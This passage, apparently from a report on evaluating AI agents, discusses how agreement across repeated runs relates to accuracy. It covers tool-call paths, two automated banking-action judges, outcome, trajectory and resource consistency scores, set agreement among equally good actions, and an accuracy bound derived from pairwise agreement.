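| Full paths, with arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

The 45% is close to 33%, the minimum possible for three runs. The implied pairwise agreement is 88% to 93% for decisions but only 12% to 27% for full paths.

Part of this gap is unavoidable, because there are three possible decisions and countless possible paths. Many differences in paths are harmless, such as the same reason worded in two ways, but others change the evidence the model has. On one case, Sonnet called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and always escalated. Two runs found a record of 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation, while the third searched for a slightly different phrase and found nothing.

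Runs that follow the same path can still end in different decisions. In the earlier study of replayable agents, Khatchadourian found three compliance cases in which GPT-OSS 20B called the same tools in the same order in all eight runs but did not reach the same decision every time. The logs recorded only the tools' names, so the arguments passed to them may have differed.

Comparing averages can hide mismatches between decisions and tool sequences. In older records of Qwen 2.5 7B, both had an average modal share of 99.6% over 100 cases, but only because two opposite differences canceled out. In one case, all eight runs recorded a decision to fix the data automatically, but only seven called the tool that applies the fix. In the other, all eight called that tool, but seven recorded "quarantine" as the decision.

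Those seven may be default labels, which can't be told apart from decisions in the old logs. Even a few defaults could change a result. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the modal share was 93.7% for decisions and 88.7% for tool sequences. Khatchadourian calculates that this gap could disappear if as few as 16 of the 300 decisions were defaults. In the 2026 runs, the software rejected unreadable replies instead of filling in a default label.

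Agreement also can't show that something is missing from every record. Khatchadourian ran two small models on eight arithmetic cases, 48 runs in all, and each model repeated its decisions and tool calls exactly. Deleting the first call from every record left agreement at 100%, as did deleting all the calls. A check that the required tools were present caught only half of the altered records, because the tools were optional in the other half. Comparing the records with a separate log, written as each tool finished, caught all of them.

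### A more consistent judge that was wrong more often

Khatchadourian also tested the language model DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and the decision model Jev 1.13 as automatic judges of whether a banking agent may carry out an action. Each judged 108 invented situations three times. Explicit rules, which the judges didn't see, determined whether the right verdict was to allow the action, block it, or send it for review.

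| | DeepSeek | Jev |
|---|---:|---:|
| Modal share | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Verdicts that matched the rules | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Situations with the same wrong verdict three times | 9 of 101 | 46 of 105 |

Choosing the judge with higher agreement would have meant choosing the less accurate one. Some of Jev's mistakes were mild, because it often blocked actions that should have gone to review under the rules, and either verdict stops the action for the moment. If "block" and "review" count as one verdict, DeepSeek was correct in 97% of cases and Jev in 76%, as calculated from the published counts. Jev never allowed a forbidden action, but it blocked 40 of 107 permitted actions and allowed 36 of 108 actions for which evidence was missing.

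### Outcome, trajectory and resource consistency

Rabanser and colleagues deal with some of these problems by scoring three things separately:

- **Outcome consistency** measures whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail.
- **Trajectory consistency** compares how often the runs used each type of action, and in what order.
- **Resource consistency** compares cost, time and number of calls. For each resource, it divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean. It then averages these ratios and converts them to a score on which identical runs get 1.

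The overall consistency score is the average of the three component scores. The outcome score is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, so an agent that always fails still gets an outcome score of 1.

Rabanser and colleagues have a good reason for this. If an agent fails on the same tasks every time, its owner can find the cause or keep it away from those tasks. Both are much harder if the agent fails on different tasks each time.

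However, the score depends on accuracy. With two outcomes, it is the same as Bennett's S, except that it also pairs each run with itself. Like S, it doesn't correct for the agent's overall failure rate. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of success on every task. With five runs per task, its expected score is 0.85, even though it has no fixed set of tasks that it can do. If it improved to a 50% chance on every task, its expected score would drop to 0.20.

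Rabanser and colleagues found that, across 15 models on two benchmarks, smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. For outcome consistency, a simpler explanation is that weak models fail the hard tasks every time, which counts as perfect consistency.

Readers comparing published scores also need to know which formula produced them. Rabanser and colleagues thank readers for spotting a mistake in the outcome calculation of an earlier version. Princeton University's *Methodology* page for the same framework has a different formula, which gives 0 to any task with mixed results and so measures only whether the runs were unanimous. According to the page, trajectory consistency compares only successful runs, so there would be nothing to compare for an agent that always fails.

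### When several actions are equally good

Disagreement between runs is not always a fault, because two choices can be equally good. Suppose the two best ways of repairing a file each work 90% of the time. An agent that picks between them at random has a pairwise agreement of 50%, while an agent that always picks a repair with a 10% success rate has perfect agreement.

Giving the two good repairs the same label would raise the first agent's agreement to 100%, but a researcher must first know that they are equally good. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, studied attempts to find this out by experiment. They froze agents at the point where a task had gone wrong and tried three ways to recover: retrying the step, verifying the result, or replacing the agent. For each batch of trials, they recorded the set of actions with the best results, including all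 ties. Set agreement is how often two separate batches produce the same set, so it measures the consistency of the experiment's results rather than of an agent's choices.

Set agreement can be high because every action fails. On 12 failed tasks, with GPT-5.6 Luna and one trial per action, the two batches' sets of winning actions matched 85.4% of the time, but the winning actions succeeded in only 1.4% of new trials. In every match, all three actions had failed in both batches and so tied at zero. The low success rate was partly due to the setup. Across the three models tested, 487 of 864 runs failed because the model didn't follow the required protocol.

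Set agreement can be low even when the chosen actions work well. On 24 planning problems, set agreement for GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 40.4% with one trial per action to 8.3% with four, while the winning actions still succeeded about 76% of the time. More trials can lower agreement because they break ties between equally good actions by chance. If three actions each work 90% of the time, one trial often leaves them tied with one success each, and two batches of trials produce the same set of winners 55% of the time. With four trials per action, chance usually breaks the tie, and the two sets match only 18% of the time.

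A list of winners can't show how well the winning actions work. Two actions with success rates of 90% and 80% produce the same pattern of wins and ties as two with rates of 20% and 10%. Swapping successes and failures turns one case into the other without changing the gap between the two actions' totals.

Xu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting four numbers:

- set agreement;
- the share of comparisons in which the sets matched only because every action had failed;
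- held-out success, which is how often the chosen action succeeds in trials that played no part in choosing it;
- pooled success, which is the average success rate of all the actions.

The same approach works for an agent's choices. A researcher can report how often two runs chose the same action, how often both chose one of the best actions, and how often those actions succeeded.

Establishing the best set takes a lot of data. The statistical test that Xu and colleagues used identified the best action 97.9% of the time with 128 trials per action when that action was 40 points ahead, but less than 0.1% of the time even with 512 trials when it was 6 points ahead. They also prove that no test with a controlled error rate can reliably confirm an exact tie. A more practical approach is to decide in advance what difference in success is too small to matter, or to merge only actions that are equivalent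 by construction, such as "buy" and "hold" for a trading agent that is already fully invested.

### What agreement can support without an answer key

If each case has exactly one right action, disagreement sets a limit on accuracy. Let p be the chance that a run is right on a given case. Two independent runs are both right with probability p², and whenever both are right, they match. Pairwise agreement on that case is therefore at least p², and averaging over cases gives

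accuracy ≤ √(pairwise agreement)

If a standard allows only one right action per decision, an agent with 64% pairwise agreement can't be right more than 80% of the time. The Bitcoin agent that used gemini-3-pro-preview had an implied pairwise agreement of at most 42%, so its accuracy was at most 65% by any such standard. High agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, since an agent with 100% agreement could be always right or always wrong.

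Agreement shows whether decisions are reproducible and can help a developer check whether an update changed the agent's behavior, but it doesn't show whether the update was an improvement. The autocratic chair in the simulated surgery department made more consistent decisions because its instructions reduced noise but added bias.

Agreement can help a reviewer decide which cases to check first, but checking only the disagreements would have missed most of Claude's errors on the HotpotQA questions. The reviewer therefore also needs to check a random sample of the cases on which all runs agreed. If a sample of 60 contains no mistakes, the error rate among unanimous decisions is probably below 5%.
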